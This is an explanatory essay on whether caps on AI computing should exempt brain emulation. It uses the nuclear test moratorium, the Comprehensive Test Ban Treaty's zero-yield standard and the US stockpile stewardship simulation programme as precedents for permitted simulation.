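# Permitted simulation under the nuclear test moratorium and supercomputer export controls, and what it shows about exempting brain emulation from AI compute caps

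## Why would a cap on AI computing need an exemption for brain emulation?

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power that anyone may gather in one place or use for one AI training run. Proposals to halt the development of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems would impose such caps. A brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce how that brain behaves. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but recent estimates suggest that doing so would require a machine in the same class as large AI clusters. A cap aimed at AI would therefore probably stop human brain emulation too, unless its drafters exempted it.

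### What a compute cap limits

A cap can limit the rate of computation or the total amount. The rate is measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs each second, and capping it effectively limits how many chips someone may link together. Because chips differ, drafters convert them to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which is 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, a coarse number format that suits AI work. The total is measured in FLOP, the number of operations in one training run, however long it takes. If a cap limited only chips, a developer could train for years on a small machine. A limit on operations alone is hard to enforce because an outsider cannot easily see how many a machine has performed.

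The drafters of a cap worry about what an AI system can do, but nobody can measure that reliably before the system exists. Computing power isn't dangerous in itself, but it is a usable stand-in because training with more of it has tended to produce more capable systems, and because the chips are physical objects that few firms make and that inspectors can count. Better algorithms also produce more capable systems, but they are harder to control because they can be copied onto a memory stick.

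A cap on computing applies regardless of what the chips are used for, so ten thousand chips that simulate neurons count for as much as ten thousand chips that train a language model.

### What an emulation would need

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses the example of a diary to distinguish emulation from imitation. A language model trained on someone's diary can copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none, because it reproduces the inner workings of the brain that wrote the diary.

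To make a brain emulation, researchers would have to record the activity of living brains, then preserve a brain, slice it, and image it finely enough to trace every neuron (nerve cell) and every synapse (a junction between neurons). The imaging destroys the brain. They would then adjust equations until the model's activity matched the recordings. Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons guesses that the first human emulation could arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but adds that it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer.

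How much computing a human brain emulation needs depends on how much biological detail it has to copy, which is an open question. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap that most later work starts from, gives a figure for each level of detail. AI Impacts (2015) lists the figures for the three levels that participants in the roadmap's workshop found most plausible. Emulating the firing of neurons would take 10^18 FLOP/s, adding the electrical behaviour of cell membranes would raise that to 10^22, and adding the cells' chemistry would raise it to 10^25. At roughly 10^15 FLOP/s per H100, these come to about a thousand, ten million and ten billion H100-equivalents. Zanichelli and colleagues quote a wider range from the same roadmap, 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, which includes levels that the workshop thought less likely.

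Recent estimates are near the bottom of that range. Zanichelli and colleagues modelled each neuron as five connected compartments and concluded that emulating a human brain would need a cluster about as capable as Colossus, which the AI company xAI built from 100,000 H100 chips. An emulation of the worm or the fly would fit on a single modern graphics processor (GPU). The five-compartment model leaves out long-term changes in the synapses, so a brain emulated this way could not form new memories.

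A memo posted to online forums in 2026, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, gives the arithmetic behind that estimate. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. The model updates each one 10,000 times a second, at roughly 8 operations per update, which comes to about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The neurons add only about 2%. But most neurons fire just a few times a second, so for nearly all of those updates, no signal has reached the synapse. If the program updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, and uses less precise numbers, the requirement falls to between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s, even with long-term learning added back.

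The number of chips falls by much less than the number of operations, because the chips must still hold the current state of every synapse. Those states take up several petabytes, and one H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. The memo estimates that one emulation running at roughly human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, costing $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Any figure below the top of that range assumes that researchers can delete the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has validated for this purpose. Schons gives a similar number, 20,000 GPUs, for a human brain made of the simplest model neurons, and also attributes it to the movement of data in and out of memory. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) identifies the same bottleneck.

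The H100's rating of 989 trillion FLOP/s comes from circuits specialised for dense matrix arithmetic, which brain simulation cannot use. For such simulation, the memo puts the chip at 67 trillion FLOP/s at 32-bit precision, or about twice that at 16-bit. Under a cap measured in H100-equivalents, an emulation project would therefore use up its allowance without getting most of the performance that the unit implies.

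Some researchers think even these figures are too low. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) cites an analysis according to which simulating human-scale connectivity with even modest realism is far beyond today's supercomputers and probably requires neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons.

The closest thing to a trial run was a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China. According to Schons, researchers there simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 GPUs at 1/120th of natural speed, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses. The simulation had about as many neurons as a human brain but was far from an emulation of a person. An earlier paper, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital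 human brain* (2022), describes a cluster of the same size with a peak of 151 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 150 H100-equivalents, ignoring differences in precision.

All of these machines are large by the standards of a strict cap. The draft agreement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that favours a halt, would cover any linked set of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents. The Fudan run would exceed that threshold roughly tenfold, and a human emulation would exceed it by a factor of 600 to 2,500 on the memo's figures. Even a mouse brain emulation would need about 20 GPUs on Schons's simplest model, which is close to the threshold.

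A cap on total operations is harder to apply. Running an emulation for one day at 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but this is not obviously training. Fitting the equations to data beforehand looks much more like training, but Zanichelli and colleagues decline to estimate how much computation this takes because it varies so much with the model and the data.

### Should emulation continue during a halt?

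One argument for letting brain emulation continue during a halt on frontier AI is that an emulation might have human values from the start, because it copies a human. People who want the halt generally fear that nobody knows how to give frontier AI such values. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a strategy of speeding up emulation so that software minds with human motives exist before, or alongside, unaligned AI. One condition of the strategy is that human-level AI does not arrive too soon. A halt would meet that condition by law, so the strategy looks best under a halt. Emulation also has ordinary scientific uses, such as letting researchers run some experiments on mental illness before trying them on living people.

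Supporters of the safety case have grown less confident. It was Schons's main motive at first, but he now says he is less certain because AI has advanced so quickly.

The 2026 memo is more sceptical. It finds emulation valuable only if copies of trusted people really do reduce the danger and a global moratorium holds long enough for the technology to mature, and it puts the chance of both at about 1%. Without a moratorium, AI systems would do the same thinking for a tiny fraction of the price, and even with one, an emulation would cost tens to hundreds of times more per hour of thought than the living person. The emulation might also be a poor copy. Common drugs and small genetic differences alter how people learn and feel, so slight errors in the rules for how synapses change could produce someone "effectively drunk or insane".

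The memo expects emulation to follow human-level AI by a year or more, because AI would do much of the science. If a halt stopped AI short of that level, emulation would lose that help and take decades. An exemption for emulation would therefore have to last through several generations of chips and several changes of government.

The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises a different objection, that the research does harm until it fully succeeds and will probably stall before then. It argues that researchers will understand some of the brain's learning methods long before they understand all of them, and that AI developers are better placed than anyone to use a partial understanding. On this view, researchers will also be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning, which tends to make the result more capable without making it more human.

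The memo argues that the effect is small. It says neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI, and it roughly estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. The essay replies that neuroscience has contributed little because it has not advanced very far, so its record tells us nothing about a project that comes close to succeeding. That seems right, but it also makes the essay's claim hard to test in advance. One commenter who mostly agrees with the essay would still exempt whole-brain wiring maps, which he considers a net benefit. The worry predates the essay; Foresight Institute noted in 2023 that people had already raised it without reaching a consensus.

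While the cap holds, developers cannot use an algorithm borrowed from the brain in a very large training run. But if the algorithm needs far less computing than present methods, it undermines the cap, which works only as long as dangerous systems need a lot of chips.

A more immediate problem is that the hardware used for emulation can also run AI. The memo estimates that the 20,000 H100-equivalents that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a frontier AI model. Whoever permits the emulation also permits the cluster, so they have to know what it is running.

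### Exemption and exclusion by definition

Emulation could be lawful under a cap in two ways. An exemption permits something that a rule's wording would otherwise forbid or restrict. Exclusion by definition means that a ban's definition does not cover the activity, so nobody needs permission.

Suppose a café has a sign that reads "No dogs". A guide dog can come in because the café makes an exception for guide dogs. The café has to decide which dogs qualify, and it can attach conditions, such as a harness. A cat can come in without an exception or conditions because the sign doesn't cover cats. But if the café changes the sign to "No animals", the cat is no longer allowed in, and the cat's owner can't point to an earlier permission because the café never gave one.

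Whether emulation needs an exemption depends largely on how the cap is worded. A cap on the number of linked chips covers emulation as written, so only an exemption would help. A cap on AI training might not cover a running emulation, in which case the dispute would be over whether fitting the model counts as training.

American policy offers a precedent for each arrangement. The United States has carried out no explosive nuclear tests since 1992, and its weapons laboratories have relied heavily on supercomputer simulation to maintain the arsenal, under a programme called stockpile stewardship. The restriction applies to explosions, so the simulations are lawful without an exemption.

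The second precedent is US export controls on supercomputers. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export computers above a performance threshold to certain groups of countries, and new computers kept exceeding the threshold. A foreign buyer who obtained a powerful computer under licence had something close to an exemption, with conditions on who could use it and for what.

A precedent can show that an arrangement was workable, in that institutions ran it for years and its failures are on record, but not that it will work again with a different technology and different incentives. One difference is that a faithful brain emulation would actually do the thinking that the original brain did, whereas a simulated warhead destroys nothing.

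## How did the nuclear test ban leave room for simulation?

The United States conducted its last nuclear test, code-named Divider, under the Nevada desert on 23 September 1992. The US government counts 1,054 American tests from 1945 to 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Since then, a law, a treaty and the policy of successive presidents have held testing back.

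### The 1992 law

Congress imposed the moratorium by amending a spending bill. Much of the argument over the amendment, named for Senators Hatfield, Exon and Mitchell, was about an exemption for tests that would make weapons safer.

The House had voted to stop all tests for a year unless the former Soviet Union tested. The Senate Appropriations Committee preferred to let the president approve any test for safety purposes. Senator Johnston, who defended the committee's version, said that the laboratories planned four or perhaps five tests that year and that all but one were for safety, according to the Congressional Record for 3 August 1992. The committee's exemption would therefore have covered nearly all the planned tests.

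Hatfield's text limited both the number and the purpose of tests. As offered, it barred all tests until 1 July 1993, then allowed at most 15 until 30 September 1996, when all underground testing was to end. No more than five could take place in any reporting period. The president had to send Congress a report before each period, and Congress had 90 days to reject it. With narrow exceptions, the laboratories could test only warheads they had fitted with a modern safety feature, such as an explosive that is hard to set off by accident. One exception allowed one reliability test per period if the president certified that it was vital to national security. Another let Britain use one of the permitted tests.

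Congress weakened that last rule before the amendment became law. The surviving provision, *50 U.S.C. § 2530*, bans underground tests after that date "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test", in which case the ban ends.

The laboratories used none of their 15 permitted tests. On 3 July 1993, two days after the law first allowed one, President Clinton extended the moratorium until at least September 1994. Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl (2016), in *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship*, quote his promise to "explore other means of maintaining our confidence" in the weapons. Reis led the team that worked out those means, chiefly laboratory experiments and supercomputer simulation. Clinton extended the moratorium again, and the period for permitted tests ended in 1996.

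The American rules once contained an exemption for nuclear tests, with a purpose, a quota and a procedure, but it expired unused. A president had to request each round of tests, while simulation could go ahead without a request because the law had never restricted it.

### What the treaty bans

Meanwhile, governments at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva were negotiating a permanent worldwide ban and had not settled whether it should allow very small nuclear explosions. Some in Washington wanted to allow them. A 1995 Senate defence bill authorised a programme of hydronuclear experiments, which release only a tiny amount of nuclear energy. The Congressional Record shows that Exon, Hatfield and others proposed removing the programme from the bill. On 11 August 1995 Clinton announced that the United States would support a "zero yield" treaty, banning even very small nuclear explosions.

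The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. Its central provision, Article I (reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026), forbids each party to conduct "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" and obliges it to prevent such explosions anywhere under its control. Parties may not cause, encourage or take part in anyone else's nuclear explosions either. The words "any other" also rule out peaceful nuclear explosions, which could otherwise have served as cover for weapons tests.

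Article I bans nuclear explosions and doesn't mention computers, laboratories or weapons design. A program that calculates how a warhead would explode falls outside the ban by definition, so it is lawful. The treaty sets no conditions on such programs and creates no body to license them.

The drafters also left "nuclear explosion" undefined. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2017) notes that the treaty does not specify in technical terms which activities it allows. That omission has caused a good deal of trouble for experiments with real plutonium, but never for simulation, because no plausible reading of "explosion" covers a calculation.

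### Where the zero-yield standard draws the line

The zero-yield standard is an interpretation of the ban that forbids any experiment from producing a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. When a plutonium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Suppose each split causes *k* further splits on average. If *k* is below 1, the reaction is subcritical and dies out. At *k* = 0.9, the rate falls to about half a percent of its original value after fifty generations. If *k* is above 1, the reaction is supercritical and grows without outside help. At *k* = 2, a single split leads to enough splits after eighty generations to use up about half a kilogram of plutonium.

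In 2019 the State Department described the treaty as banning "any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind". The Congressional Research Service quotes this wording and says that the treaty "contains" the zero-yield standard. That is slightly misleading, since the phrase "zero yield" does not appear in Article I. The Arms Control Association, a US group that supports the treaty, instead bases the standard on the negotiating record.

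Five activities show how the standard works in practice.

| Activity | What happens | Supercritical chain reaction? | Status under the zero-yield standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | A nuclear device explodes | Yes | Banned |
| Hydronuclear experiment | Explosives squeeze plutonium or uranium until a chain reaction starts to grow, but it stops after releasing very little energy | Yes, briefly | Banned |
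| Subcritical experiment | Explosives squeeze plutonium, but too little of it to sustain a chain reaction | No | Permitted |
| Laser fusion | Lasers compress a pellet of hydrogen fuel until nuclei fuse | No | Permitted |
| Computer simulation | A program calculates the physics of an explosion | No | Permitted |

This matches the US government's account. When the Clinton administration sent the treaty to the Senate in 1997, its article-by-article analysis listed computer modelling, laser fusion and subcritical experiments among the activities the treaty does not prohibit.

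A hydronuclear experiment and a subcritical experiment can look almost the same from outside. Both use conventional explosives and fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction, and the legal difference is whether *k* passes 1, even for an instant. The United States had conducted 34 subcritical experiments under the moratorium by May 2024, and officials said in 2023 that they would increase the rate to three a year by the end of the decade. According to NTI's *Stockpile Stewardship* (2023), these experiments have been controversial because states usually carry them out underground at their old test sites for safety, where outsiders have trouble confirming that they stay subcritical. NTI suggests sharing data from the experiments so that other countries could look for signs of an explosion.

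Despite the similar name, a hydrodynamic test raises no such doubt, because the laboratories replace the plutonium with a metal that behaves similarly but cannot sustain a chain reaction. They then photograph the implosion with X-rays.

Laser fusion is permitted even though it releases nuclear energy on purpose. The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 lasers at a tiny fuel capsule. In December 2022, a shot there released about 3 megajoules of fusion energy, which was more than the lasers delivered to the target and roughly equal to the energy in three-quarters of a kilogram of TNT. "Zero yield" is therefore a loose name for the standard. The State Department's wording concerns a supercritical chain reaction, in which nuclei split, and the lasers cause fusion without one.

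Not all governments have accepted the American zero-yield reading. Britain and France follow it, but Russia and China may consider hydronuclear experiments lawful, according to a National Academies report cited by the Congressional Research Service. Since 2019 the State Department has accused Russia of experiments that exceeded zero yield. It can judge Russia by this standard, but the treaty text that Russia accepted does not define that limit.

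### The dispute over banning more than explosions

India led the opposition to a ban that covered only explosions. It argued that countries with long test records and advanced laboratories could keep improving their weapons by other methods, while other countries could not catch up. It wanted a ban on weapons development itself and a timetable for nuclear disarmament. Several other non-aligned states shared the complaint about laboratory work.

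The technical part of India's argument was sound. NTI says that simulations and laboratory experiments can help countries design new weapons as well as maintain old ones, and that countries that have tested have an advantage because they can check their simulations against real test data. A ban on explosions alone therefore hinders a country with a thousand past tests much less than it hinders a country with only one, as India had in 1996.

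The treaty addresses this complaint only in its preamble. As the Arms Control Association notes, the preamble recognises that ending explosions will constrain the "development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons". But a preamble states a treaty's purpose without adding duties, so a weapons designer who uses better simulation to improve a warhead works against a stated aim of the treaty without breaching Article I.

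The United States could hardly have accepted a treaty that also banned simulation, because simulation was the substitute that made the ban on explosions acceptable to the government. Clinton backed zero yield only after the energy secretary and the laboratory directors assured him that they could look after the arsenal without tests. Reis and colleagues record that he later told the Senate that American acceptance of the treaty depended on a stockpile stewardship programme with a broad range of experiments.

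The narrower ban was also easier to verify. An underground explosion shakes the ground, and the treaty sets up a worldwide network of sensors to detect such signals. A calculation leaves no trace outside the building, so enforcing a ban on weapons simulation would have required inspectors to enter each nuclear power's most secret laboratories and work out what its programs were for. Governments had already failed to agree on much less intrusive inspections. According to NTI, Soviet resistance to on-site inspection of suspected underground tests prevented a comprehensive ban in the early 1960s, so the 1963 treaty covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

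Verifiability can't be the whole explanation, though, because the zero-yield standard also forbids hydronuclear experiments, which are very hard to detect. The Arms Control Association concedes in *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* that banned experiments at the old test sites might go undetected. The nuclear powers that accepted zero yield were willing to ban an activity they could not reliably detect if they could do without it, but they could not do without simulation.

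The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva works by consensus, and IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) reports that its negotiations closed on 9 August 1996 without unanimity. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which needed only a majority and adopted the treaty on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against.

### What binds the United States today

The treaty is not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023. Ratifications by other states do not count toward the 44, so the treaty came no closer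 to taking effect when Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in the summer of 2026.

The US Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 senators for it, 51 against and one voting "present". Approval required a two-thirds majority. Under customary international law, a country that has signed a treaty should avoid defeating its purpose while ratification is pending, but this duty ends once the country makes clear that it will not join. Kimball (2025), who directs the Arms Control Association, reports that the Trump administration has declared that it will not seek the Senate's consent. It is arguable whether this declaration ends the duty, since the United States has not withdrawn its signature.

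The 1992 law gives even less protection. Under its own terms, its ban on underground tests ended when India and Pakistan tested in 1998. The 1963 treaty still forbids tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and a 1974 treaty forbids underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons. Congress also bars spending on the ability to test in the atmosphere. But no treaty in force and nothing in the 1992 provision, as it stood in late 2024, prevents a president from ordering a smaller underground test. The Washington Times (2025) reported a new policy on underground tests in the defence bill of December 2025, so the law may have changed since.

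The moratorium therefore rests on policy. Presidents of both parties have kept it, and Trump's 2018 nuclear review restated it. The government has also kept the means to resume testing, and aims to be able to do so within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order, a target that dates from 1993.

### The moratorium since October 2025

On 29 October 2025 President Trump posted that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and that this would begin immediately. Axios' *Why the U.S. stopped testing nuclear bombs* (2025) gives the full wording, which does not specify the kind of test, and officials have since given different accounts.

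Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon gave the mildest interpretation of the plan. In an interview that Defense Daily's *Trump* quotes, he described it as "systems tests" of a weapon's other parts, without a nuclear explosion. The zero-yield standard already permits such tests, so on his account the policy had hardly changed. But when asked about underground detonations on *60 Minutes*, Trump replied that the United States would test "like other countries do".

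In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, gave a reading much closer to Trump's. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026), which argues for resuming tests, reports that DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament the president had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield. DiNanno also accused China of conducting a secret explosive test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for others with yields of hundreds of tons, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026).

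There is little public evidence for the charge. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from a Polish research institute, noted later that month that no other government had confirmed it, although it fitted earlier speculation by independent experts. China called the accusation an excuse for American testing, according to *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations* (Zhou, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper. Russia also denies testing, and President Putin has said it would respond in kind if other countries tested.

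If "an equal basis" means matching the alleged Russian and Chinese tests, the United States would have to abandon the zero-yield standard, because even the smallest such test involves a supercritical chain reaction. The case for doing so has more to do with matching rivals than with maintaining the stockpile. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that Jill Hruby, a former head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories, thinks such low-yield tests would provide some extra information but that stockpile stewardship does not need them.

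On 24 March 2026 DiNanno told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the administration had not decided what a testing programme would look like. He did not rule out underground explosions, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026). Simulation would remain legal if testing resumed, because its legality never depended on the moratorium, but there would be less reason to rely on it so heavily.

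By early October 2026 the United States had not resumed explosive nuclear testing. A large underground blast took place at the Nevada site on 30 September, but NNSA (2026) described it as a chemical explosion intended to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests.

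## What kept the weapons simulation programme going for thirty years?

The test ban allowed weapons simulation but provided no money for it. To replace explosions with calculations, the weapons laboratories needed computers and programs that did not yet exist, and Congress would have to fund the work every year for decades. Congress did so largely because of a political exchange in the mid-1990s, in which the laboratories accepted the end of testing and the government promised them a large programme of experiments and simulation in return.

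### The exchange

Of the three US weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts of a warhead, and Sandia is responsible for the rest. In the early 1990s all three faced budget cuts, and the government had halted new weapon designs. When Victor Reis took charge of the weapons complex in August 1993, the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told him to shrink it. *Delivering Insight* (Larzelere, 2009) quotes Reis as saying, "The first thing I had to do was to save the Laboratories". He added that the test ban provided the reason for doing so. Livermore commissioned the book, and Larzelere had helped to run the programme it describes, so it is unlikely to be biased against the programme.

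Reis believed the laboratories needed big experiments and big computers. The computing part became the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), later renamed Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC).

The laboratory directors took some persuading. Bruce Tarter, who ran Livermore at the time, later said he had been "very skeptical". Ernest Moniz, energy secretary in 2015, recalled that the directors "got a little bit wobbly" about their assurances to Congress, according to Physics Today's *Program to characterize US nuclear stockpile declared a success* (2015). President Clinton relied on those assurances when he backed a zero-yield treaty on 11 August 1995. He also said in his *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* (1995) that the administration and Congress would have to support stockpile stewardship "over the next decade and beyond". The same day, *Statement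 from Secretary Hazel R. O'Leary on President Clinton's Announcement* (1995) promised that the programme would sustain a strong base of scientists, engineers and facilities.

Congress had not yet agreed to any of this. In June 1995, ASCI's newsletter reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee strongly questioned the approach and saw underground tests and hydronuclear experiments as the only near-term alternatives. But when the budget passed after a government shutdown, ASCI received $85 million for its first year, compared with the $45 million the president had requested.

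### The safeguards

Clinton set six conditions for American participation in the treaty, usually lettered A to F. International Information Programs' *Fact Sheet*, a State Department document, lists them:

- A: a stockpile stewardship programme that includes a broad range of experiments
- B: modern laboratories, with research that will attract and keep good scientists
- C: the ability to resume testing if the treaty ceases to bind the United States
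- D: research into better ways of monitoring the treaty
- E: intelligence on other countries' nuclear weapons
- F: readiness to withdraw from the treaty if the government can no longer certify a key weapon

Under Safeguard F, the secretaries of defence and energy take advice from the laboratory directors, the commander of US Strategic Command (which would use the weapons in a war) and the Nuclear Weapons Council (a joint body of their two departments). If the two secretaries then tell the president that they no longer have high confidence in the safety or reliability of a weapon type they consider critical, the president, after consulting Congress, "would be prepared" to withdraw from the treaty under its clause on supreme national interests and conduct whatever tests were needed.

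This wording left the president free to decide against withdrawal, and Clinton said he did not expect any president to face the choice. Still, safeguard F gave Congress a reason to fund the simulation programme that few research programmes have. If Congress cut the programme's budget too far, the directors might have to report that they could no longer vouch for a weapon, and a debate about nuclear testing would follow.

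The safeguards were presidential policy. The Senate later rejected the treaty, so safeguard F never provided a way to withdraw from a treaty in force, but the parts that concerned the laboratories still took effect.

### The annual assessment

Clinton also created a yearly certification of the arsenal, which Congress wrote into law in 2002. The three laboratory directors and the commander of Strategic Command must assess whether each type of weapon they are responsible for is safe, reliable and militarily effective, and whether the United States needs an underground test to resolve any problem with it. Their reports go to the secretaries of energy and defence, who must pass them to the president unaltered, with their own conclusions. The president then forwards everything to Congress.

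The Department of Energy's *25 Years of Accomplishments*, a history of ASCI and ASC, calls simulation results a cornerstone of these assessments. Because the assessments have a legal deadline every year, a director who has to sign a statement about a forty-year-old warhead needs up-to-date calculations from the computing programme each time.

The arrangement's obvious weakness is that the directors judge whether their own laboratories' tools are good enough. They also have an incentive to avoid both too much doubt, which could bring back testing, and too much confidence, which could suggest that the programme no longer needs its budget. Los Alamos and Livermore check each other's work, which helps, but both benefit from the programme. Whether or not their conclusions deserve trust, the yearly duty plausibly kept the programme funded.

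### Where the 100-teraFLOP/s requirement came from

In September 1994, at a workshop in Santa Fe, Reis told scientists and computer manufacturers that they had ten years to make the simulations good enough. If they failed, he said, the laboratories would have to go back to testing, which would probably not be an option. Sandia Lab News' *Sandia's heritage in Advanced Simulation and Computing* treats the speech as the programme's call to action.

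Reis had two reasons for the deadline. First, many weapons were already older than their designers had intended, and nobody knew exactly how long-term radioactivity would affect their parts. Second, only scientists who had worked on real tests could properly judge whether a simulation reproduced one. Those scientists were ageing, and the laboratories expected most of them to leave within ten years.

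That same year, Randy Christensen and Charlie McMillan at Livermore estimated how fast a computer the laboratories would need. They chose a demanding problem, the boosting of a primary. The primary is the fission bomb that sets off the rest of a thermonuclear weapon. Boosting means that a little hydrogen gas inside it undergoes fusion and releases neutrons, which split more of the plutonium. Larzelere reproduces their calculation:

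1. A two-dimensional simulation of boosting, at sufficient resolution, took 500 hours on a Cray Y-MP, a leading supercomputer of the time.
2. Moving to three dimensions would multiply the work by 1,000, to 500,000 hours.
3. Better physics would multiply it by about 100 again, to 50 million hours.
4. An analyst needs an answer within about 100 hours, or four days, so the job would take the power of 500,000 Crays.
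5. Each Cray had a peak speed of 333 million FLOP/s, so the total came to about 167 trillion FLOP/s, or 167 teraFLOP/s.

The second step, from two dimensions to three, is needed because ageing can damage a weapon unevenly. A two-dimensional program assumes that the weapon is symmetrical around an axis, so that one slice can represent the whole, but a crack or a corroded patch may be on one side only. The program divides the slice into small cells and calculates what happens in each. Extending the grid through a thousand steps in the third direction would produce a thousand times as many cells, which matches the factor Christensen and McMillan used.

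The third step was to replace fudge factors. Scientists did not fully understand the physics of the weapons, so older programs contained numbers that they had adjusted until the output matched a test. This worked well enough while the weapon remained as tested. Once it aged or received new parts, the adjustment might be wrong, and there would be no new test to correct it. The new programs would therefore have to calculate more of the behaviour from basic physics. *Computer Simulations in Support of National Security* (1998), an article in Livermore's magazine *Science & Technology Review*, describes how teams calculated the behaviour of materials atom by atom, then used the results to build models at larger and larger scales.

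Resolution also mattered because, if the cells are too coarse, an analyst who sees something odd in the output cannot tell whether it is an arithmetic error or a real effect that nobody knew about. Christensen and McMillan predicted that analysts would be able to tell the difference at 100 teraFLOP/s. ASCI's planners adopted that figure as their goal, assuming that more efficient programming would cover the gap between 100 and 167 teraFLOP/s.

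This was a good-faith order-of-magnitude estimate. The factor of 100 for better physics is the least certain part, because the teams had not yet written the equations involved. Christensen and McMillan expected later research to push the figure both up and down, and hoped that the changes would balance out. Los Alamos and Sandia repeated the calculation and agreed with it. But all three laboratories stood to receive the machines, and outside scrutiny was limited because the required cell size was classified. In the spring of 1996 their directors were still giving Congress different numbers. Sandia's director asked for a hundred- to thousand-fold improvement in hardware and software combined, while Los Alamos's said ten-thousand-fold.

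Politically, though, the exact number probably mattered less than having one. Because the number was derived from a stated problem and had a target date, ASCI could show Congress its progress every year.

The goal of 100 trillion FLOP/s was about 7,300 times the speed of Livermore's best computer in 1994, which ran at 13.7 billion FLOP/s. If computing power doubled every two years, the pace that Science & Technology Review took as normal, closing that gap would take 26 years. The goal was only about 600 times the speed of the world's fastest computer at the start of 1995, a machine in Japan that reached 170 billion FLOP/s on Linpack, a standard speed test that involves solving a large set of equations. Moniz later described the goal as 10,000 times faster than the world's fastest computer, which seems too high. By April 1998 the record stood at 1.8 trillion FLOP/s, and the planners wanted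 100 trillion by 2004, which still required about twice the normal pace.

### Was the goal met?

The laboratories got the computing power they needed by linking thousands of ordinary processors, of the kind sold for desktop computers, instead of relying on a few specialised ones. When ASCI began, many experts thought such machines would be impossible to program or break down constantly.

The table lists the main machines. Its speeds mix theoretical peaks with test results, so only large differences mean much.

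| Machine | Year | FLOP/s | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red (Sandia) | 1996 | 10^12 | Simulations of weapon shipping containers in accidents |
| Blue Pacific (Livermore) and Blue Mountain (Los Alamos) | 1998 | 3 × 10^12 each | The first three-dimensional simulations of an exploding primary (1999) and secondary (2000) |
| ASCI White (Livermore) | 2000 | 1.2 × 10^13 | Atom-level calculations of how high explosives behave |
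| Purple (Livermore) | 2005 | 10^14 | Classified weapons calculations by all three laboratories on one machine |
| Blue Gene/L (Livermore) | 2005 | 3.6 × 10^14 | Simulations of molten metal solidifying, atom by atom |
| Roadrunner (Los Alamos) | 2008 | 10^15 | The first large-scale use of accelerator chips alongside ordinary processors |
| Sierra (Livermore) | 2018 | 1.3 × 10^17 | Assessment of a refurbished cruise missile warhead |
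| El Capitan (Livermore) | 2024 | 1.7 × 10^18 | Routine three-dimensional studies at high resolution |

ASCI met its goal of 100 teraFLOP/s in 2005, by its own way of counting. The contract for Purple added the theoretical peak speed on one workload to the sustained speed on another, and required a total of 101 teraFLOP/s. The machine scored 111 by that measure, according to Tech Monitor, but reached only 60.5 on Linpack. Blue Gene/L, installed the same year, passed 100 by so much that the method of counting hardly matters, although its early work was on materials rather than whole weapons.

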